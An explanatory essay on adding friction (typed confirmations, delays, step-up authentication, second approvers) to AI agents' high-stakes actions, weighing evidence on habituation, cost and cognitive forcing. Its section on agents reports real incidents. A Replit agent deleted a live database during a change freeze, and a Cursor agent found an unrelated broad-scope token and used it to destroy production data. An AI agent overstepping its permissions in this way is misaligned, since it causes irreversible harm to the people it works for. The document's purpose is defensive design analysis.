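# Deliberate friction for high-stakes actions by AI agents: delays, confirmations and second approvers

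## What deliberate friction is and why it is proposed for AI agents

Deliberate friction is extra time, effort or people that a system is designed to require before an action can go ahead. Banking, medicine, transport and security have long relied on it. Software designers now apply it to AI agents, which act through software tools on someone's behalf, because agents can delete data, move money and change live services. The approver is the person who must consent to such an action, and friction changes what the approver must do before it happens.

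Suppose a developer at a small company tells an agent to clear out old test data. The company's cloud account holds `customers-1`, an unused test copy, and `customers-2`, the live customer database, which stores every order the company takes. The agent asks for permission to delete `customers-2`.

### What the developer would face

The lightest safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse an action just before the agent takes it. The developer sees a line of text and clicks one of two buttons. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued the prompts in current agent products and found that some contain only "Allow this action?", some show the raw command, and a few include an explanation of the risk. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) recommends labelling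 the button with the action, so that the developer would click "Delete customers-2" instead of "Yes".

Typed confirmation requires more effort, because the delete button stays inactive until the developer types specific text, usually the name of the resource being deleted. Some products require a fixed phrase instead. In an example from Smashing Magazine, the mailing-list service ConvertKit makes users type "DO IT" before they remove subscribers. Cloudscape, a design system for web interfaces, defaults to the word "confirm", typed below a warning that names the resource in bold. Typing `customers-2` makes the developer at least glance at the name, unless they paste it, whereas they could type "confirm" without knowing which database they are about to delete.

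A forced delay is a wait before the developer can confirm an action, or before a confirmed action takes effect. In the first design, the confirm button stays grey for ten minutes. In the second, the developer can approve at once, but the deletion happens ten minutes later and somebody can cancel it before then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a short version of the second design for medium-risk actions, in which the agent proceeds and the user sees a notification and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel.

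Step-up authentication requires a user who is already signed in to give fresh or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive operation. After a developer signs in, any person at the keyboard or program running in that session can act under the developer's name. Requiring a fingerprint before a sensitive operation interrupts that access. Re-authentication is a simpler variant in which the developer enters the same password again.

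A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can happen. The request to delete `customers-2` would also go to a colleague, and the deletion would go ahead only if both people agreed. Some agent products already distinguish this second approval from the user's own confirmation. Workato's *User confirmation* separates a user's check on what an agent is about to do from "business approvals", which go to a different person. Agno, a framework for building agents, lets a developer require both for the same refund, so that the user confirms they want it and an administrator approves the amount.

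Any rule that can block an action can also block it when it is urgent. Suppose the database server has run out of disk space, orders are failing, and the colleague who must approve the deletion is asleep. The developer uses a break-glass override, an emergency way round a normal restriction, to delete `customers-2` and free the space, then explains the decision in the morning. Organisations usually log these overrides and review them afterwards. But if the database is the wrong one, the override has bypassed the last person who might have noticed. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a milder way to deal with an absent approver. After a timeout, the request passes to a secondary reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which here would be to leave the database alone.

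### Slips, mistakes and habituation

Whether any of these steps would save the database depends a good deal on why the developer was about to say yes.

The developer may know that `customers-2` is live but still click on it when they meant to pick the other database in the agent's list. This is a slip, which the psychologist Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined as performing an action that the person did not intend. His later *Design rules based on analyses of human error* similarly describes slips by computer users as cases where the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it.

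Or the developer may wrongly believe that the company moved its customers to another system last month and that `customers-2` is unused, and so pick it deliberately. This is a mistake. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes mistakes as cases in which "we do the wrong thing believing it to be right". In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguishes slips and lapses from mistakes by asking whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse of memory. If they did, but the outcome was still not what the person wanted, the plan itself was probably inadequate.

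A second look has a fair chance of exposing a slip, because a slip conflicts with something the person already knows. The developer who meant `customers-1` and has to type `customers-2` may stop halfway through. The same check can miss a mistake, because the name on the screen is the one the developer has in mind. To correct a mistake, the developer needs new information, such as a line showing that the last order arrived four seconds ago, or word from a colleague who knows that the move never happened.

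Slips and mistakes are not always easy to tell apart. Norman did not count errors in choosing goals or making decisions as slips, but he did count "mode errors", in which a person misreads the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. In his example, a user of an experimental text editor typed the word "edit" while the program was in command mode, which destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. A developer who wrongly thinks a window is connected to the test server makes the same kind of error. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 shows how one design can lead to both slips and mistakes. UXmatters (2020) classes the alert as a mistake from the point of view of the employee who sent it. But the US Federal Communications Commission criticised the software for using the same interface and confirmation wording for drills and real alerts,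 and for letting a single employee both issue an alert and confirm it, flaws that are also relevant to slips.

Suppose the developer has approved forty harmless requests since breakfast, and the request to delete `customers-2` is the forty-first. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from Rankin and colleagues (2009), is "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", and it excludes tiredness of the senses or the muscles. Writers on agents call the problem "approval fatigue", and *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* gives "warning fatigue" as a term for habituation to security messages. Both names are slightly misleading, because even a well-rested developer can habituate simply because the forty requests looked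 alike and ended well.

Habituation makes both kinds of error harder to catch, and it can also cause slips directly. Norman described "capture errors", in which a well-practised routine takes over from a similar but less familiar one. In his example, he sets out for the fish shop but follows his usual road and ends up at home instead. In the same way, a developer who intends to refuse anything that touches live data can press "Allow" out of habit.

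### Three things friction might do

Friction might make the approver think. In human–computer interaction research, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes "positive friction" as small, intentional slowdowns that interrupt automatic responding and encourage more effortful reasoning. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) uses "productive friction" for a similar idea and counts time itself as one of its forms. The typed name and the greyed-out button are both meant to prompt this kind of reasoning, but they can succeed only if the developer thinks about the database during the extra seconds or minutes.

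Friction can also serve to prove who is approving an action. The fingerprint check does this, but it may not make a developer think any more than a click would. Such proof matters more once software can answer prompts. OpusDNS's *Approvals and confirmations*, the documentation of a domain-name service, describes this difficulty. When a program requests a costly or destructive action, one way to confirm it is to repeat the identical request with a confirmation token attached. The server can check that the token belongs to exactly that action but not that a human saw anything, so the user has to trust the program making the request to have asked.

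Friction can also give other people the time or power to intervene. A second approver can refuse the action. A delay between approval and deletion gives the developer and their colleagues time to cancel the deletion. This can work even if the approver paid no attention, but somebody has to notice the problem before the delay ends. If `customers-2` goes offline as soon as the developer approves, while its data stays in storage, orders fail and the company finds out within minutes. If the database keeps running until the delay ends and nobody is notified, people may have no reason to check it in time.

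The same device can serve different purposes. A ten-minute delay before the button works is meant to make the developer think, while a ten-minute delay after it is pressed gives people a chance to prevent the damage. A second approver might know independently what `customers-2` contains, or might only hold a veto and never use it. Evidence about one function therefore does not automatically apply to another. If people do not read prompts, that counts heavily against requiring a typed word to make them read, but much less against letting anyone reverse a deletion until Thursday.

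### Why agents

Incidents similar to the example have already happened. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for running car rental businesses.

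Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of its systems, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave control over everything in the company's account at Railway, the cloud host. The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give instructions, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the API required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

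Railway did have friction for volume deletions, but only on its website. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made there, while one made through the API took effect immediately. Agents tend to use the API. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions so that, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), neither a runaway script nor "an overeager agent" could wipe out data in a single exchange.

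Abdelwahab also argues that older safeguards rest on assumptions that hold less well for agents. Agents act faster than people and take more steps. A person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. It may not accurately distinguish a test system from a live one. After an error it tends to carry on, where a person would stop and ask for help. He proposes to "make the destructive thing slow" and to make recovery fast. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a typed volume name or an approval by text message or email. Approval by message seems stronger, since an agent that can send a deletion command can generally also fill in a name.

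Neither remedy works unless the software recognises the dangerous action. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's report from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 emptied all 22 tables of a personal project's live database. The agent had run a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool clears a scratch database before making the comparison, and the agent had given it the address of the live one. A permission prompt displaying the command would have shown a comparison, and the approver would have had to infer the deletion from one of the command's arguments.

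Current design guides therefore start by sorting actions. AWS and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* both propose three tiers: the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies a person about medium-risk ones, and stops for explicit approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds rules that block some actions outright, and warns that the approach works only if actions are sorted accurately. If someone has mislabelled `customers-2` as test data, the system may treat its deletion as routine and never prompt the developer.

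### The dispute

Many AI agents already ask a person for approval at the moment of action. Wang and colleagues found some form of this runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. Most of it adds little friction, and the most common design lets the user allow or refuse an action and apply that answer to later requests, for example by choosing "always allow". The only heavier mechanism in their list of response options is a step-up requirement that administrators can set in Cursor.

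Supporters of friction think one-click prompts fail because approving them takes so little effort, and that requiring a typed name or an enforced pause would restore the deliberation that speed and repetition erode. Critics expect the harder step to become another habit, and an irritating one, until people remove it. Removing it is easy, since a user can grant approval for a whole session or switch on a mode that skips the prompts. Others will keep the step but find a workaround, an informal practice that satisfies or avoids a safeguard without achieving its purpose. HSE notes that people who take such shortcuts usually mean well and want to get the job done.

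Microsoft has long advised software designers to reserve confirmations for actions with significant or unintended consequences, and to make serious errors physically awkward to commit by accident. This advice is harder to follow with agents because they take more actions of every kind, including consequential ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that too many prompts lead users to approve by reflex, while too few leave the agent able to do irreversible damage. The disagreement is about whether a harder step at the developer's forty-first request would get the request read or would only send the developer looking for the setting that turns the step off.

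## The view that friction makes people think again

The case for friction begins with why people approve requests without looking at them. Dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. As Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) point out in *To Trust or to Think*, System 1 gets most daily decisions right, and experts depend on it. A developer who reasoned from scratch about each of forty harmless requests would get little else done. But the forty-first request looks like the others, so the developer approves it just as automatically and loses `customers-2`.

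Buçinca and colleagues apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that people seldom weigh each recommendation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on their overall impression of how good it is. This would account for how little explanations have done to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Some people seem to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and an approver could treat an agent's stated reason for a deletion the same way.

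Urgency, like familiarity, keeps people in System 1. Chen and Schmidt (2024) distinguish the two in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*. People on autopilot have stopped noticing, whereas people in a "hot state" notice but act on impulse. Chen and Schmidt suggest waiting periods for hot states and, for autopilot, interruptions that widen attention, such as a dialog box that prompts reflection before a user quits a program. The developer would be on autopilot by the forty-first routine request. With the disk full and orders failing, they would be closer to a hot state and relieved by an offer to free some space.

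In both cases, supporters expect an interruption to give people a chance to switch to slower, more deliberate thinking (System 2). They do not expect this to work for everyone or with every form of interruption.

### Cognitive forcing functions

Doctors have for some time used cognitive forcing functions, which are steps at the moment of decision that disrupt automatic judgement and push the person to reason. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether similar steps would make people less willing to follow bad advice from an AI.

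The researchers analysed answers from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without the AI. Two simple designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one hid the suggestion until participants clicked to see it, one made them decide before seeing it and then let them revise, and one delayed it by 30 seconds.

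The interesting cases are those in which the AI was wrong:

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it on which ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed it on the whole decision | – | 30% | 26% (difference not significant) |
| Got the whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Bad advice from the AI made people less accurate on the first choice, and forcing them to engage recovered a little under half of that loss. People with no AI still did best on the questions where the AI was wrong. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did no better than the simple ones. Supporters of friction can fairly give that last result less weight for irreversible actions, since catching one wrong deletion may justify a good deal of unnecessary thought about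 correct ones.

The experiment is less useful for choosing between safeguards. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether a plain wait works as well as having people decide first. The wait also came before participants saw the AI's suggestion, when they could form their own view, whereas a greyed-out "Delete" button makes the approver wait after the agent has proposed an answer.

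Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. On average, they also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. A clearer pattern was that the individuals who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that users may reject effective designs.

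The benefit was also uneven. The researchers split participants by "need for cognition", a trait that reflects how much a person enjoys mental effort. Both halves became better at spotting the right ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11% correct on the whole decision, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was too small to distinguish from chance. Only the people high in the trait trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. The researchers suggest using the strongest interventions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the outcome.

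*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also supports deciding first. In two experiments, participants read witness testimony and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty, with help from a supposed AI that sometimes contradicted the testimony. Those who gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its interface has one button to confirm the rating and another to change it, much like a permission prompt. The paper reports that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

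An agent could apply this finding by asking the developer which database is obsolete before naming its own choice. Few permission prompts are likely to do this, because an agent usually asks for approval after it has chosen what to propose.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the approver's in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's step-by-step plans for five writing jobs, along with the drafts that followed from them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group only had to click "Proceed". Another had to work out what the AI had assumed in choosing a particular step, a third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

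The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often and the "what if" group most often, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions question than with no question. The study therefore does not establish that either question helps. In both analyses, however, accuracy differed significantly between the two questions, which suggests that the content of an interruption matters as well as its presence.

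### Slowing down payments

Economists who advise payment regulators have reached a similar view by studying fraud. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, criminals deceive people into sending money themselves, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its own customer. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, puts losses at around £0.5 billion a year, from more than 180,000 victims.

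Axiom Economics names four main biases that fraudsters exploit. The first is vulnerability to scarcity: people who are short of money or company focus on that need and more readily believe an offer that meets it. The second is willingness to trust, which helps a fraudster who imitates a bank or the tax authority. The third is the representativeness heuristic, by which people judge how plausible something is by how closely it resembles the real thing. A buyer on a convincing copy of a shop's website may therefore overlook an absurdly low price. The fourth is susceptibility to being rushed. A caller who tells someone that thieves are emptying their account right now is trying to keep them in System 1, the fast, intuitive mode of thinking, until the money has gone.

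Axiom Economics recommends "deliberation and delay". A bank should prompt the customer to ask whether the offer or emergency is plausible, and slow the payment enough for them to consider the answer. British regulators already require cooling-off periods for finance contracts on similar grounds. Axiom Economics also allows for a version that takes no longer overall but has the customer spend more of the time reflecting and checking.

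Axiom Economics suggests concentrating warnings on risky payments, judged by the payee, the reason for the payment and the amount, and removing them from safe ones. Most transfers are legitimate, and slowing them has drawbacks. Customers who see the same warning on every payment may also develop what the report calls "cognitive fatigue" and "muscle memory", and stop responding to it. Timing may also matter, because by the payment stage some buyers are psychologically committed and want to get the spending over with. A warning on the marketplace where they found the offer might reach them sooner.

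Some experimental evidence supports using friction selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tracked how far users trusted an AI assistant and forced a pause only when trust was high. These pauses reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate.

Axiom Economics based its recommendations on the behavioural literature and did not evaluate banks' current warnings. It acknowledged that some nudges have had small effects and that some findings in the field have failed to replicate. Separate research has tested scam warnings directly.

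Judging by the report's own figures, the benefit of a delay would also be limited. Investment scams made up 4% of cases in 2024 but 32% of the money lost, or about £18,600 a case, against roughly £660 for purchase scams. Axiom Economics thinks victims of investment scams are unlikely to choose quickly, so slowing the payment seems best suited to rushed purchases, where the typical loss is much smaller.

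### What a pause cannot supply

Someone who has spent weeks studying a fake investment has had time to think, but they lack a fact that would expose the fraud or a reason to look for one. Likewise, the developer who wrongly thinks `customers-2` is unused could spend a ten-minute delay going over the same false belief.

Medical researchers have disagreed for years about what causes diagnostic errors. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, some blame mainly biases in fast reasoning, which slowing down might prevent, while others blame flaws such as gaps in knowledge. Extra time fills a gap in knowledge only if the doctor uses it to find something out.

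O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half had to complete a checklist called SLOW, with questions about whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved 2.8 cases on average and the other group 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial ended with 76 usable participants, though its design called for about 168, and the checklist group did not take significantly longer than the other group. Some may have clicked through the checklist, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of slowing down. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes research in which trainee doctors who were told to slow down did spend longer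 but were no more accurate.

Forcing functions have also failed with AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If the same is true of approvals, a prompt that displays the time of the last order in `customers-2` should help more than one that only delays the developer.

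It also matters what people spend the extra effort on. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One chatbot required users to draft their own answer before it replied, and another blurred its reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and the time taken. Chen and Gero concluded that friction helped when people put the extra effort into the task and got in the way when they spent it on managing the interface. This finding favours having people type a database's name rather than "confirm".

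Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment in which MIT's Renée Gosline and the consulting firm Accenture used coloured highlighting to draw attention to possible errors and omissions in AI-written company summaries. With two kinds of highlighting, people caught more problems without taking significantly longer. The highlighting both interrupted them and showed them where to look, so the result is weak evidence about interruption alone. Users' opinions seem a poor guide to which friction works. The people who caught more problems were no more likely to report that the highlights had made them more accurate, while the doctors whom O'Sullivan and Schofield interviewed liked a checklist that had no measurable benefit.

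Supporters can accept much of this, but reply that good friction also gives a person who begins to doubt something useful to do next. Axiom Economics wants warnings to carry "salient calls to action". It doesn't specify what these should be, but it does suggest prompting people to scrutinise the credentials of whoever is asking for the money. The developer needs more choices than "Allow" and "Deny", because denying the action leaves the disk full. Buttons to view recent activity, ask a colleague or take the database offline without erasing it would let them act on a vague suspicion with little downside.

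Some designers use "a way out" differently, to mean permission to skip the friction. For *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers AI-generated ideas in fragmented, delayed or cryptic form, and concluded that such friction should be escapable, "a nudge, not a trap". They studied creative work, where a bad idea does little harm, and they distinguish friction in that setting from friction meant to protect people in high-stakes tasks. One of the designers who rejected the friction outright had been copying the AI's output word for word. In an approval system, the option to skip friction would appeal most to people who already approve everything.

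## The view that friction becomes habit and wasted effort

In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Jef Raskin, the interface designer who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued that when people always answer a confirmation the same way, the answer becomes part of the command. Someone who deletes files all day soon learns "delete, OK" as one movement. "OK" is then no longer a separate decision, so the box neither prompts the thought that supporters of friction expect nor gives the person a real chance to change their mind.

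Raskin did not think people who confirm commands out of habit were careless. According to notes on his book at MeatballWiki, a collaboratively written website, habits are useful because they free people to focus on other tasks, and confirmations are bad because users "will develop a habit of confirming the command". Critics of friction therefore see little point in telling approvers to resist such habits.

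Platt's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* makes the case most bluntly, challenging readers to recall even one time they were grateful for a confirmation box and clicked "No". Platt wrote that he had never done so or seen anyone else do it. This is weak evidence, since people may forget the slips they catch in time. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, restates Raskin's argument in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), a post on Artima, but adds that there are several arguments against it, especially in the extreme form Raskin favoured. tianpan.co's *The Are You Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, claiming that within a week users confirm an agent's emails by reflex, even one addressed to the wrong person.

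Raskin's reasoning also applies to heavier friction if the required response never changes. A developer can learn to type "confirm" by reflex, or to switch to another window while the button is greyed out. Typing a database's name is harder to do by reflex because the correct name differs from one request to the next.

### How quickly people stop looking

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track brain activity while people repeatedly viewed computer warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that.

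Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each. Eighty were warnings that always looked the same. Another 80 were "polymorphic" warnings, which changed between showings by gaining a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The rest showed ordinary software. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where the eyes came to rest. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. It recovered by about 0.4 overnight, which was too little to offset the decline.

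Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not stop it. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for the unchanging warnings and 0.20 for the changing ones. Over the whole week, attention to the changing warnings fell only about a fifth more slowly.

Few people see 160 warnings in half an hour, and people can look at a warning without heeding it. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week experiment in which people saw an average of just under five permission warnings a day as they installed apps on mobile devices. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed. Among those who saw changing warnings, the rate fell more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that small changes in appearance led users to notice and heed warnings 20%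 more of the time. The number of warnings is more useful to critics, because if five a day are enough to weaken people's response, an approver could habituate on far fewer than forty requests a morning.

### Friction that resists habit

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether friction could hold people's attention after repetition. They asked participants, 872 of whom finished, to answer as many pop-up questions as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and a line of text showed how many questions they had answered. About halfway through, the "No" button became active and the line changed to an instruction to press it and finish early.

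With an ordinary pop-up, only 14% of people pressed "No" the first time a line in it told them to, and about six in ten never did. Showing the line in yellow on black made almost no difference. Five designs that blocked "Yes" until an animation finished or the participant did something worked much better, with between 44% and 74% pressing "No" the first time. The most effective design required people to retype the line. People with the slower designs also saw the pop-up fewer times before the instruction appeared, roughly 22, but this does not explain the gap. Among people who saw the ordinary pop-up only 22 times beforehand, about as few noticed the instruction as in the first ordinary pop-up group.

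Because everybody in that experiment had already seen many pop-ups, it could not show how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups who had seen fewer. For pop-ups with no special design, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to a change in the text by two-thirds. Some of the blocking designs also became less effective with repetition, but the two that forced people to interact with the changing text did not.

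That result supports Raskin's explanation but weakens the case against all friction. People seem less able to perform the required action by habit when it depends on what the prompt contains. However, the experiments lasted minutes, and participants only had to read an instruction that let them finish early.

An earlier experiment in the 2013 paper shows that people can read a prompt and still make a bad choice. While reviewing online games, participants saw what looked like a request to install a browser plug-in from either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the plug-in from Microsoft and 61% installed the one from the fake publisher. Among people who had to retype the publisher's name, 60% installed the Microsoft plug-in and 32% still installed the fake publisher's.

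Retyping therefore roughly halved the bad installations. Yet 31 people typed the fake name and went ahead, and 23 of them could later pick it out from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling but installed the software anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. More friction of the same kind would probably not have stopped them, because they had already noticed the warning sign and dismissed it.

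### The cost of users' time

Friction that people do pay attention to can still cost more than it saves. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a rational choice. By his rule, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

He gives the example of an attack that catches 1% of users a year and takes ten hours from each victim. The average user loses six minutes a year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

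Herley then applied the rule to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. He valued one hour from each of America's 180 million online adults at $2.6 billion in total, and complained that security experts treated users' time as free.

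Herley thought experts make this error because they judge advice against the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. His extreme example was browser warnings about invalid security certificates. He found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm, and almost all the ones people saw were false alarms. Similarly, an approver who has seen thousands of harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

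Herley did not conclude that security advice is worthless, and he acknowledged that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. His examples concern modest losses, which banks usually reimbursed, whereas an agent can delete a company's records in seconds. His method is therefore easier to apply to agents than his conclusion. His question of who bears the burden also applies to agents, because the developer spends time on each prompt while the company bears most of the loss from a bad deletion.

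Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, studied the same trade-off by interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. They found that employees' decisions to comply with security rules depended heavily on the burdens and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves. People tolerate security demands up to a limit, which Beautement and colleagues call the compliance budget, and comply less beyond it. They advise organisations to use this budget where compliance matters most. *Comply or die is dead*, a follow-up based on interviews with 126 employees, also identified conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

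These interviews suggest that an unnecessary prompt wastes a few seconds and also uses up patience that the approver may need for `customers-2`. They do not measure how much patience approvers have or how fast prompts use it up. When it runs out, some people will turn the safeguard off, and others may leave it on but stop reading the prompts.

### What a prompt must catch to pay for itself

Suppose the developer's company handles 10,000 approval prompts a year, or about forty each working day. Five of the actions are harmful and would cost £20,000 each, so the company would lose £100,000 if it approved them all. Each prompt takes ten seconds of an approver's time, which costs £60 an hour, so the prompts take nearly 28 hours a year and cost about £1,667.

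If they catch 30% of the harmful actions, they save an average of £30,000 a year, but if they catch only 1%, they save £1,000, which is less than they cost. The company breaks even at a catch rate of just under 1.7%. That rate must include only harmful actions that a lighter safeguard would have missed.

Prompts also lead people to refuse actions they should have allowed. If the approver wrongly stops 1% of the harmless actions, and each takes 15 minutes to sort out, that adds about £1,500 to the cost and raises the break-even point to about 3.2%.

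| Harmful actions caught | Loss avoided | Net result, prompt time only | Net result, with 1% of harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £30,000 | +£28,333 | +£26,833 |
| 5% | £5,000 | +£3,333 | +£1,833 |
| 1% | £1,000 | −£667 | −£2,167 |

A rate of 1% may be too optimistic for some kinds of friction. In another of their 2013 experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had a game request either harmless permission to store a website cookie or dangerous access to every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, 57% of people granted the harmless request. That fell to 36% when an animation and a five-second delay came first, and to 24% when the delay was ten seconds. For the dangerous request, the share fell from 51% to 27% and then 19%. The researchers concluded that the extra five seconds were of little use because they deterred people from both requests to a similar degree.

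If friction made the approver refuse an extra 20% of harmless actions, the company would spend about £30,000 a year sorting them out, which would cancel the whole benefit of a 30% catch rate. Developers would probably refuse far fewer, because they asked the agent to do the work, whereas the participants had little reason to care about the game. The groups who faced delays were also small, with fewer than 40 people each. Still, a fall in approvals shows that friction is working only if people still approve the right actions.

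Prompts can save more than they cost even when people habituate to them. If repetition cut the catch rate from 30% to 10%, the same proportional drop as with the ordinary pop-up in the 2014 experiment, the prompts would still avoid £10,000 of losses at a cost of about £3,167. For the prompts to stop being worth their cost, the rate would have to fall to around 3% or below. Critics have some reason to expect such a fall, since the company's approver meets a harmful request only about once in every 2,000 requests, or once in ten working weeks, and has to recognise it without an instruction to press "No". But none of these experiments measured how many harmful actions people catch after thousands of harmless approvals.

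The result also depends on the size of the harm. If each harmful action cost £200 instead of £20,000, the prompts would cost more than they saved even if they stopped all five.

### Frequent friction and rare friction

Supporters can reply that these objections apply mainly to frequent friction. Suppose the company could pick out 100 risky actions a year that included all five harmful ones. Ten-second prompts for those actions would cost about £17. Even at ten minutes each, they would cost £1,000, less than the company now spends on quick prompts for everything. Approvers would see only about two prompts a week, and they would have more reason to check them because one in 20 would be for a harmful action.

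The sources that critics cite largely support keeping some friction. Herley wanted experts to set priorities, drop outdated advice and aim the rest at the people most at risk. Beautement and colleagues advised using the compliance budget carefully, which implies that some demands are worth making.

Critics still doubt that someone who sees other prompts all day would give a rare one fresh thought. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues (2009) in which people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk or context had changed. They also cite a study by Krol and colleagues (2012) in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. A rare prompt for deletions may therefore need to look and work differently from the agent's everyday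 requests. The company must also correctly identify which actions are risky.

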